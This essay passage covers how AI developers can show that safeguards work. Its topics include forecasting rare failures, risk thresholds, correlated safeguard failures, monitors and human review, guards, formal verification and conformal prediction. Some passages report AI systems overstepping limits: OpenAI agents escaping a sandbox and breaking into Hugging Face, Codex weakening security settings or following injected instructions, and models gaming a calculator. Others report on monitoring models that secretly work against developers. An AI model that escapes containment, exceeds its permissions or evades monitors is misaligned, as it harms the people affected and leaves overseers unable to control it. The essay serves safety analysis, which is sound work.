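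Both versions of importance sampling estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt, so a developer still has to know which prompts people will use. To address this, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at what happened after release.

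Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. But overall it did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which they may be able to fix.

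Developers can't solve the problem of sample size as easily. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Developers could over-sample risky conversations and adjust the estimate to account for that, but they would first have to know which conversations are risky.

These methods are more useful for showing that a model may be unsafe than for showing that it is safe. If a developer forecasts that one query in 100,000 will reliably produce weapons advice, that is a good reason to delay release, even if the forecast is off by a factor of ten. A forecast of one in a billion does less to justify release, because nobody has checked the extrapolation at that scale.

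### Proposed limits for catastrophic AI risk

Some researchers want numerical limits for AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has called on AI companies to prove that they can keep the annual risk of losing control of their systems to one in 100 million, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. By the rule of three, a company would need 300 million years without a loss of control to prove this from experience alone. It could only prove that it meets the limit by arguing from how the system works, as aircraft engineers do.

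*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, defines a risk threshold as a direct limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. For example, a threshold might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, which does not specify the probability of harm. They also think regulators should ultimately set these limits.

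The obvious objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably. Ziosi and colleagues note that no relevant historical data exist on loss of control. Engineers estimating the risk of a reactor meltdown also have few past meltdowns to study, but they can combine long records of pump and valve failures into an estimate for the plant. AI developers have no comparable record of how often models deceive their operators. A company could easily choose assumptions that put its risk estimate just below the limit.

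The objection is strong against using a number to certify that a model is safe, but weaker against setting a limit, because even a rough estimate may show that a system fails. If credible estimates of a risk range from 1% to 20%, the system fails a limit of one in 100 million whichever estimate is right. Russell makes much the same point when he says that the companies themselves admit to risks of one in ten or more.

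Researchers are also trying to make the estimates less arbitrary. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that divides a cyber attack into steps, estimates how much an AI model would help with each, and combines the results into an overall risk. It has been applied to nine kinds of attack. The method still relies on guesses, but it makes clear which one matters most.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This seems reasonable for now, because testing a capability is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But a company still has to estimate the chance of harm to decide which capability corresponds to which risk, so a bad estimate would put the threshold in the wrong place.

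The "reasonably practicable" rule is less demanding because a company can often apply it without knowing the total risk. The company has to estimate how much a further safeguard would reduce the risk and how much of a burden it would impose. If a new filter would stop half of the attacks that now succeed, with little burden on ordinary users, the company should add it whether the annual risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million. The company cannot use the rule to decide whether to release the model at all, since a risk may still be intolerable after every practicable safeguard is in place.

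## Can several imperfect safeguards add up to a dependable system?

Nobody can test a single safeguard enough to show that it almost never fails, but a developer may not need one that good. Engineers in hazardous industries combine several weaker safeguards so that one failure does not lead straight to an accident. They call this defence in depth. A chemical plant might have an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a containment wall. Similarly, an AI developer might train its model to refuse dangerous requests and filter both what users ask and what the model answers.

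Suppose each of these three safeguards misses 1 harmful request in 100. If they fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that all three miss the same request is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

A few thousand test requests would be enough to measure each safeguard's 1% miss rate. To show directly that the whole system misses fewer than one in a million harmful requests, the developer would need to test three million without a failure. The developer could instead multiply the miss rates from the smaller tests, but the result is valid only if the safeguards are independent.

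### When safeguards share a weakness

A common-cause failure happens when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. If a plant's two cooling pumps run off the same power supply, the plant is little safer in a power cut than a plant with one pump.

Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's misses have the same cause, such as an omission in the written policy that the developer used to build all three. That cause accounts for a tenth of 1%, or 1 harmful request in 1,000, and all three safeguards miss every one of those requests. Each safeguard also misses about 0.9% of requests independently. The chance that all three miss is then

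0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001 + 0.0000007 ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000.

This is a thousand times worse than the result of the first calculation, even though nine-tenths of each safeguard's misses are still independent. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness barely helps, as the table shows for safeguards that each miss 1 request in 100.

| Share of each safeguard's misses with a common cause | All three miss | All five miss |
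|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

A developer can't tell from the individual miss rates which row applies. Three safeguards that each miss 1% of harmful requests could together let through anywhere from none to 1 in 100. To find out, the developer has to run the same requests through all three and count how many get past every one. If 1 in 1,000 does, a test of 3,000 requests has a 95% chance of revealing at least one joint failure. A fairly small test can therefore expose a large common cause of failure, but it cannot rule out a small one.

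### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates N-version programming to 1978. In this method, several programmers write their own versions of a program from the same specification. A computer runs the versions side by side and accepts the majority answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently.

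*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs without discussing them with one another. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To qualify, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

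The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 130 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. One of the California programs failed on all 323 inputs that one of the Virginia programs got wrong, where chance would predict less than one shared failure.

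The students had made the same mistakes independently. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way to do this is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that compilers and testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones behind. If that also happens with AI safeguards, a round of testing could lower every safeguard's miss rate while increasing the proportion of remaining misses that the safeguards share.

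The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and the researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But they had originally concluded only that a system built from several versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that extra versions are useless. That is hard to dispute, so anyone who multiplies failure rates needs to show that the failures are independent.

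### Why AI safeguards may fail together

Different AI safeguards could fail for the same reasons. A developer may build its refusal training, filters and monitors from similar models trained on much the same text. It may also use one written policy to define harm for all of them, and one set of tests to decide when they are good enough. If the training text rarely covers a dangerous subject, or the policy omits it, every safeguard could fail on it in the same way.

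Buying a filter from another company would remove some of these causes, such as a gap in the developer's own policy, but not necessarily the rest. In the radar experiment, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so separate teams and teachers had not prevented them. Attackers also have good reason to look for a weakness common to all the layers.

This dependence on models may increase. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI regards this as crucial because its safeguards would then improve along with the models they protect against. This would help, since people could not read everything that thousands of agents do. But a blind spot common to the company's models could affect both the model that misbehaves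 and the model that should catch it.

A safer way to add variety is to combine safeguards that work by different means, such as a filter that classifies text by its meaning and a blocked network connection that stops text regardless of its meaning. Text that the filter misclassifies is unlikely to get past the block as well, although both could still fail for a shared reason, such as an administrator misconfiguring them.

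### OpenAI's four layers

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of protection: alignment, which means training the model to behave as intended; sandboxing, which confines the model to a restricted computing environment; safeguards that block harmful activity; and monitoring. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring, and it cuts the computers off from the live internet.

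The sandbox has to become looser when people start using the model for practical work. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of the policy by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. The company then depends more on alignment, technical controls and real-time monitoring.

Four layers of safeguards give fewer than four chances to stop some harms, because not every layer works against every harm. If a user asks for help with a weapon, a sandbox is largely irrelevant because the answer itself is the danger. A monitor that raises an alert half an hour later may help the company ban the user, but the user already has the answer. Only the model's own refusal and the blocking safeguards can prevent that harm, and both may depend on language models. The sandbox and the monitor both matter a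 great deal, however, if a model tries to reach the internet during training.

OpenAI's evidence that the layers work includes a required safety review before a model moves to the next stage and tests in which teams of its strongest models try to break out of their restrictions. These tests are a sensible check on a sandbox because the attackers are as capable as the models it must contain. They are less informative about a more capable future model, which might find a flaw that all the current ones missed.

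OpenAI also tested its newer monitoring on records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. But this is a single incident, and OpenAI already knew about it when it expanded the monitoring.

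These tests don't give a failure rate for the whole system. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses misbehaviour in open-ended real use. Without that rate, the company could not calculate a combined one even if the layers were independent. Its decision that the layers are sufficient is therefore a judgement, which outsiders are only starting to check. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements under which METR will assess the company's monitoring, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will assess whether existing safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developers.

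### Misses and false alarms

A filter can miss something harmful, or it can raise a false alarm and block something harmless. Either rate means little without the other.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes safeguards against users who try to extract a model's hidden reasoning in order to train another model. In the company's automated tests, these attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Because both the model and its safeguards changed, the comparison does not show which caused the drop. The figures also don't measure how often the new safeguards obstruct ordinary users.

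*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for both errors for a different kind of filter, one that checks an agent's actions rather than users' attempts at misuse. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and must get permission for actions that go beyond it. A separate agent, Auto-review, decides whether to give that permission.

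Auto-review rejected 90.3% of the actions in artificial tests where Codex went further than it should have, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. It rejected 99.3% of actions that resulted from instructions an attacker had hidden in the material Codex was reading, but only 90.2% when the tests also included deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review allowed most of the extra cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. The miss rate therefore depends partly on where the testers draw the line between harmful and harmless.

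Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. Its false-alarm rate was therefore about 0.9%, or a little less if staff had approved some requests they should have refused.

When harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can block mostly harmless requests. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a filter blocks about 90 of them but also about 900 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 11 blocked requests would be harmful.

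Adding layers makes false alarms more common. If three filters each block 1% of harmless requests, and any one of them can block a request, together they will block about 3% if their false alarms are independent. The figure could be as low as 1% if they all block the same harmless requests. Filters that make similar mistakes are worse at stopping harm when layered, but they also block fewer harmless requests, so a developer who only counted user complaints might prefer them.

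How many false alarms to tolerate depends on what a miss would cost. For a tool that looks for bugs in code, OpenAI accepted a slightly lower catch rate so that programmers would trust the warnings. It wanted findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Catching an ordinary bug prevents modest harm, and a programmer who gets too many false warnings may ignore them all. The same formula would justify a warning about a mass-casualty weapon even if the warning was very probably wrong, because the harm prevented could be enormous. But someone has to estimate those harms, and ordinary biologists bear much of the burden if a filter blocks their work.

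### People make errors too

Human reviewers, whom companies often propose as the last safeguard, also make mistakes, and how often depends on what they have to do. Before Auto-review, Codex users had to approve the agent's requests themselves or turn off the restrictions. Trębacz and colleagues found that some users had given permission in advance for a whole class of commands. They warn that others approve commands they don't fully understand, because they lack expertise or are tired of being asked.

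In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. Auto-review rejected 7 of the 720. A person who approved all 720 without reading them would have agreed with Auto-review 99% of the time, and could easily have mistaken that for good judgement. With Auto-review, the agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections and stopped to ask the user about the other 3, so the user could give each question more attention than if they had to review all 720 actions.

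The drawback is that the user never sees the harmful actions that Auto-review wrongly approves. The place of a person in the system therefore matters as much as the person's skill. Suppose an automated reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions and a person misses 20%, and their errors are independent:

- If both check every action and either can block it, they miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.
- If the person sees only the actions that the automated reviewer flags, and makes the final decision, they stop 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and miss 28%.

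Adding the person cuts misses to a fifth in the first arrangement and nearly triples them in the second. This comparison makes the first arrangement look better than it is, because a person who had to check everything would probably miss far more than 20%.

OpenAI's monitoring resembles the second arrangement, because people see only activity that the automated system considers suspicious. Help Net Security reports that, under the company's rules for likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default because it reduces the risk that reviewers will wrongly dismiss an alert. A developer could measure the reviewers' miss rate by planting known violations among the alerts and counting how many they dismiss.

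### A simple guard around a complex model

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest another way to build a dependable system from an unreliable model, which is to put simpler systems around the AI. They call such a system a "guard", and it can prevent dangerous behaviour. Engineers understand the guard almost completely, so the safety argument can rest mainly on it. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to establish that the AI itself is safe, and they see a range of positions between the two.

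A guard works well where a machine has known safe limits. Suppose a model controls the heating of a chemical reactor whose contents become dangerous above 180°C. A separate switch measures the temperature and cuts off the heat at 170°C. Because the switch responds only to temperature, it works equally well whether the cause is a hallucination, a software bug or sabotage.

The model's error rate still matters. If the switch fails once in 10,000 demands and the model makes a dangerous mistake once a month, the reactor will overheat about once in 830 years. If the model makes such a mistake every day, the reactor will overheat about once in 27 years. But engineers can test the switch on a bench and count how often it has to act, which is much easier than predicting everything the model might do. Mathematical proof can add assurance if the guard is simple enough.

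A guard also needs a safe state to put the system in. Knight and Leveson describe how two separately written programs controlled railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. Trains could wait at a red signal, so nobody needed to know which program was right. On the Airbus A310, a similar disagreement disconnected the system that moved the slats and flaps on the wings. Because the aircraft couldn't stop in mid-air, the crew relied on backup procedures to land. Neither arrangement would catch a mistake that both programs made identically.

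This approach is harder to apply when the guard has to interpret its surroundings. A switch can work from a thermometer reading alone, but a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting a cyclist must first recognise the cyclist, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will need AI. They suggest protecting those guards with successively simpler ones, until the last is a conventional system that engineers can check thoroughly.

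For open-ended text, it is hard to see what the last guard would be, because no instrument measures harm in a paragraph. The same explanation of how a poison affects the body could help a doctor, a novelist or a murderer, and a fixed rule that blocked it would also block much medical information. A better guard would have to interpret the request and guess its purpose, so it would have to be something like a language model itself.

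Simple guards are more useful for limiting what a model can do than for judging what it writes. In an example from OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, a user who wants help organising photographs can let the agent's commands change files in the pictures folder while blocking their access to the network, so that they can't upload anything. These limits work even if the agent misbehaves, but they don't stop it from deleting the wrong photographs, because organising a folder requires permission to change it. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions remain possible inside the sandbox and relies on the model's training to make them less likely.

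A stop button can also be fairly simple. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also halts the output if it goes down, much as the Swedish signals turned red. But the 35 seconds, like OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts, start only after someone or something has noticed a problem.

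## What can proofs and statistical methods guarantee?

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test, while testing can only sample what a system might do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to supply proofs, or at least firm numerical limits on the chance of harm. Statistical methods usually guarantee only a limit on how often a system errs on average, but they also work for models that nobody can analyse.

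### A proof about a reactor

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Take again the chemical reactor that an AI model heats and a simple guard keeps below 180°C. Suppose the guard is a small controller that reads the temperature every 10 seconds and allows heating only if the reading is 170°C or lower. The three components could be:

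- World model: each reading is within 2°C of the true temperature. With the heater on, the temperature rises by at most 5°C between readings. With the heater off, it doesn't rise.
- Specification: the temperature never exceeds 180°C.
- Proof: suppose the reactor is at or below 180°C at one reading. If the controller allows heating, the true temperature is at most 170 + 2 = 172°C, so it can reach at most 172 + 5 = 177°C before the next reading. If the controller refuses, the temperature can't rise. Either way it is still at or below 180°C at the next reading, when the same argument applies again. A reactor that starts below the limit therefore stays below it.

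The proof covers every possible sequence of requests for heat, whatever the AI's reason for making them.

The reactor can overheat despite a correct proof if the world model is wrong. If the sensor reads 10°C too low, the controller can allow heating at a true temperature of 180°C, and the reactor can reach 185°C. If the chemicals start to give off heat, the temperature can rise even with the heater off.

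### The gap between the model and the world

Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that nobody can describe the physical world in symbols precisely enough for the threats that matter most. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to establish that the landing software would not fail because of bugs in its own design, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

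The problem is worse in biology. Dickson argues that proving an unfamiliar virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, the most advanced simulation of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

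A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues also make narrower proposals, such as a DNA-making machine that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. The machine would only have to compare each order with a list of known pathogens, which is far more feasible than simulating a body. But the list would not stop someone from making a new pathogen, which is among the dangers that frontier frameworks are supposed to cover.

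Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, a point co-author Nora Ammann develops in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that only puts an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature can be accurate without predicting the exact temperature. The reactor's world model likewise gives a maximum rise of 5°C and no forecast.

But looser models support weaker guarantees. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things people might do and requiring the system to be safe whichever they choose. If the list includes everything a pedestrian could do, such as jumping in front of a car, no moving car is provably safe, but if it leaves out jumping, the proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who jumps. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that anyone could build models both cautious enough to be sound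 and tight enough to be useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for a world model that is sometimes wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε per step, a system with a proof will meet its specification over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The reactor's controller takes about 3.15 million readings a year. If the world model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each reading, the formula guarantees a safe day with 99% probability but a safe year with only 4%. The reactor may be much safer, because many errors in the model would do no harm. But to guarantee a safe year with 99% probability, engineers would have to show that the model is wrong at most about three times in a billion readings, and the proof doesn't help with that.

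Their most ambitious reply is that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that sufficiently accurate world models must then be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker, human or AI, needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to rule out every harmful plan. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit so others can check them.

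Engineers can also watch for broken assumptions while a system runs. In one design that Ammann describes, an advanced AI controls the system and a simple controller serves as backup. Before each step, a program checks whether, for the next two steps, the system will stay in a state the backup could recover from. If not, the backup takes over. This way, engineers don't have to prove that the AI is safe in general. Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitoring but says it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That seems too harsh, since a monitor is useful when the guarantee's assumptions fail.

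Researchers hope AI systems can learn better world models themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent refine its model as it explores and also build a simplified symbolic version that software can analyse. The paper cites earlier work that measured the error of learned models, but the combined system is still a proposal.

### Writing down what counts as harm

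The reactor's specification is a single number, but Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify for a chatbot, because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person receiving it. A specification could instead forbid advice that the model believes to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

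A developer could use a simpler stand-in, such as a ban on any answer that names a dangerous chemical. Stand-ins like this often fail when a capable system optimises against them. For example, an AI trying to be helpful within the ban might describe the chemical without naming it.

Ammann replies that a specification can be local, listing the states that one particular system must avoid, and that it needn't cover every component. For a self-driving car, correct recognition of a cyclist is very hard to define in terms of pixels, but a collision is much easier to define. She doesn't claim that the approach would solve every problem with AI.

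Critics and supporters also disagree about how certain a guarantee has to be. Dickson understands supporters to be promising failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme described below, replies that the specification can include probabilities, so the aim is a measurable limit on risk. That is less than the word "guaranteed" suggests, but it could be very valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade, although engineers had not proved that any given bridge would stand.

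Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters cite closed, well-understood systems as evidence that the approach is feasible, but cite powerful general-purpose AI to argue that it is important. He calls the programme "vaporware" and wants to see a demonstration. His objection seems fair for chatbots and biology, but supporters have more results to point to in software.

### Britain's programme turns to software

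The main public effort to build such a demonstration is a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple directed it at first, and Ammann has since taken over.

ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system's outputs through only if they came with mathematical guarantees. It hoped to demonstrate this in physical systems and build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

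ARIA had also set aside £18 million to train specialised AI for the work. It cancelled that part in late 2025 and moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to its web page *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its June 2026 call for proposals, ARIA also invited teams to attack the verified components, which is a good way to find mistaken assumptions.

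An American military research programme called HACMS is a strong precedent for this work. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. However, the effort needed for a proof grew steeply as programs got larger.

AI could reduce that effort, and its errors matter much less here than elsewhere. A language model writes a program together with a proof that it meets its specification, and a small, well-understood program called a trusted kernel checks each step of the proof. If the model hallucinates a step, the kernel rejects the proof and the model tries again, which takes more time. A wrong proof gets through only if the kernel itself has a fault. Dalrymple adds that a model can pass a set of tests by writing code that works only on those tests, while a proof has to cover every input.

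The remaining weak point is the specification. If it only requires a program to return a list of names in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input, and somebody has to notice that this requirement is missing. Ammann expects people to spend more of their time checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs.

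Hardware can undermine a proof too. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

ARIA is funding the eight projects to find out whether AI can verify software of the size and quality that companies use, so it is too early for a framework to rely on such verification. The older results already justify some confidence in small critical components. But even perfect verified software would protect the systems around an AI model and would not make the model's answers true. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of AI-written verified software but says it is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

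### Setting a cutoff with conformal prediction

Developers can apply a statistical method called conformal prediction to a model's answers. It requires only a set of examples on which someone has checked the model's output, so developers don't need to know how the model works. In the "split" version, developers keep these examples separate from any used to train the model.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to delete doubtful claims from its answers, and the chatbot can give each claim a confidence between 0 and 100. The company would proceed as follows:

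1. Collect n questions like those that users will ask, have the chatbot answer them, and label each claim true or false. These are the calibration examples.
2. Give each answer a score, which is the lowest cutoff that would remove all its false claims. If the chatbot's most confident false claim in an answer has a confidence of 70, the score is just above 70. An answer with no false claims scores 0.
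3. Choose α, the share of answers that may contain a false claim. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the cutoff.
4. In each new answer, delete every claim with a confidence below the cutoff.

On average, at least a share 1 − α of the new answers will then contain no false claims. This is because, if a new answer comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its unknown score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places among their scores. The chance that it is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore at least k/(n+1).

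With 999 examples and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, because 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If that score is 82, the chatbot deletes every claim with a confidence below 82, and at least 99% of answers should be free of false claims.

A target of one error in a million is much harder to meet. With 999 examples, the formula gives ⌈1,000 × 0.999999⌉ = 1,000, but there are only 999 scores, so the chatbot could meet the target only by deleting everything. The position exists only if (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which means n + 1 ≥ 1/α. The company therefore needs at least 999,999 labelled examples.

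Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. With exactly 999,999 examples, there is about a 37% chance that the cutoff has a true error rate above one in a million. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the company would need about three million examples, the same number it would need to test directly without seeing a failure. Conformal prediction gives developers a rational way to set a cutoff, but it doesn't solve the shortage of evidence about rare failures.

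### Removing doubtful claims from answers

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They had the model split each answer into separate claims. To estimate confidence, they generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained each claim. They then deleted the claims that scored below the cutoff and had GPT-4 join the rest.

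The experiments used 50 inputs from each of three datasets: requests for biographies (FActScore), questions people typed into Google (Natural Questions), and mathematics problems (MATH). The table gives approximate results.

| Dataset | Answers with no false claims, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | About half |
| Google questions | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
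| Mathematics | 75% | 90% | About a tenth |

In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method deleted his date and place of birth and three supposed nominations for a literary award, but kept the newspaper he wrote for and that he had written books. Most of the shortened biographies lost about half their claims, so the method wasn't just discarding difficult biographies and leaving the rest unchanged.

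These are large improvements, and a newer model would probably have to delete less. But an error rate of 7% to 20% is still high for medicine or law. Mohri and Hashimoto also checked the guarantee by repeatedly splitting each set of 50 examples, using 25 to set the cutoff and 25 to test it. Average accuracy closely matched the target, but accuracy on individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With only 25 examples to set the cutoff, the method can't guarantee an error rate below 1/26, or about 4%.

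Deleting claims can also leave a response that is true but useless. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of *i*, the square root of −1. It got the second power wrong, and so the total too. The method deleted both mistakes, leaving two correct steps and no total. An empty response would also have counted as correct, just as the theorems on hallucination allow a model to avoid errors by declining to answer.

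*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning in which the steps depend on one another. Mohri and Hashimoto require only that each remaining claim be true. But in a chain of reasoning, a true step may make no sense once the filter has deleted the step before it, so a useful guarantee also has to cover how the claims fit together. The extension makes the answers more useful, but its guarantee still depends on calibration examples that resemble later use.

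### When the statistical guarantee fails

The most fragile part of the guarantee is the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration examples. The two sets must be "exchangeable", meaning that shuffling them together would make no difference to their statistics. Attackers break this requirement deliberately, and ordinary changes in use can also break it, such as when a chatbot calibrated in the spring gets questions about an election in the autumn.

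The average can also hide a group of users with a much higher error rate. Suppose 1 answer in 20 is about medicine. An overall error rate of 1% could then mean 15% on medical questions and about 0.3% on everything else. The company could calibrate separately for medicine, but it would need a separate set of labelled medical answers, and the medical average could still hide a higher error rate on children's doses or rare diseases.

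The guarantee doesn't make a model consistent either. Carchidi argues that a safety-critical system should be accurate and always give the same output for the same input. A chatbot could meet a 99% target and still answer the same question correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon.

Finally, the conformal method relies on people to label its examples correctly. Mohri and Hashimoto found many errors in the labels that paid crowd workers had produced for earlier studies, so they checked every claim themselves. If the labellers share a misconception, the method will preserve it. For a weapons filter, labellers would have to mark requests as harmful or harmless. This avoids having to define harm mathematically, but people must still recognise it consistently, which brings back the difficulty of specifying harm.

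### Claims a framework could support today

A developer could use conformal prediction on a filter as well as on a chatbot's claims. The developer would collect 999 harmful requests, sort them from most to least harmful by the filter's ratings, and block every new request that the filter rates at least as harmful as the 990th. On average, the filter would then catch at least 99% of harmful requests of the same kind. The method doesn't limit how many innocent requests the filter would block.

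The table applies both methods to claims that a developer might want to make.

| Claim | Possible support | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program guarding a model's weights releases them only if two employees approve | Proof | Bribery, faulty hardware or an unguarded copy |
| A small network component blocks every address that is not on an approved list | Proof | Misuse of an approved address |
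| At most 5% of answers to routine questions contain a false claim | Conformal prediction | A change in the questions, or answers with too little left in them |
| A filter catches 99% of harmful requests | Conformal prediction, for requests like the calibration examples | Attackers who write different requests |
| A model will not help anyone to carry out a mass-casualty attack | Neither | |

Neither method can support the last claim, which is the most important to frontier frameworks, because nobody has an adequate world model of biology and human attackers, or a representative sample of future attacks. A developer could prove that its access controls work and measure how often its filter misses known kinds of request, but it would still have to argue that the whole system is safe enough, given this evidence and everything it can't prove or measure.

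## How far can a safety case rest on imperfect evidence?

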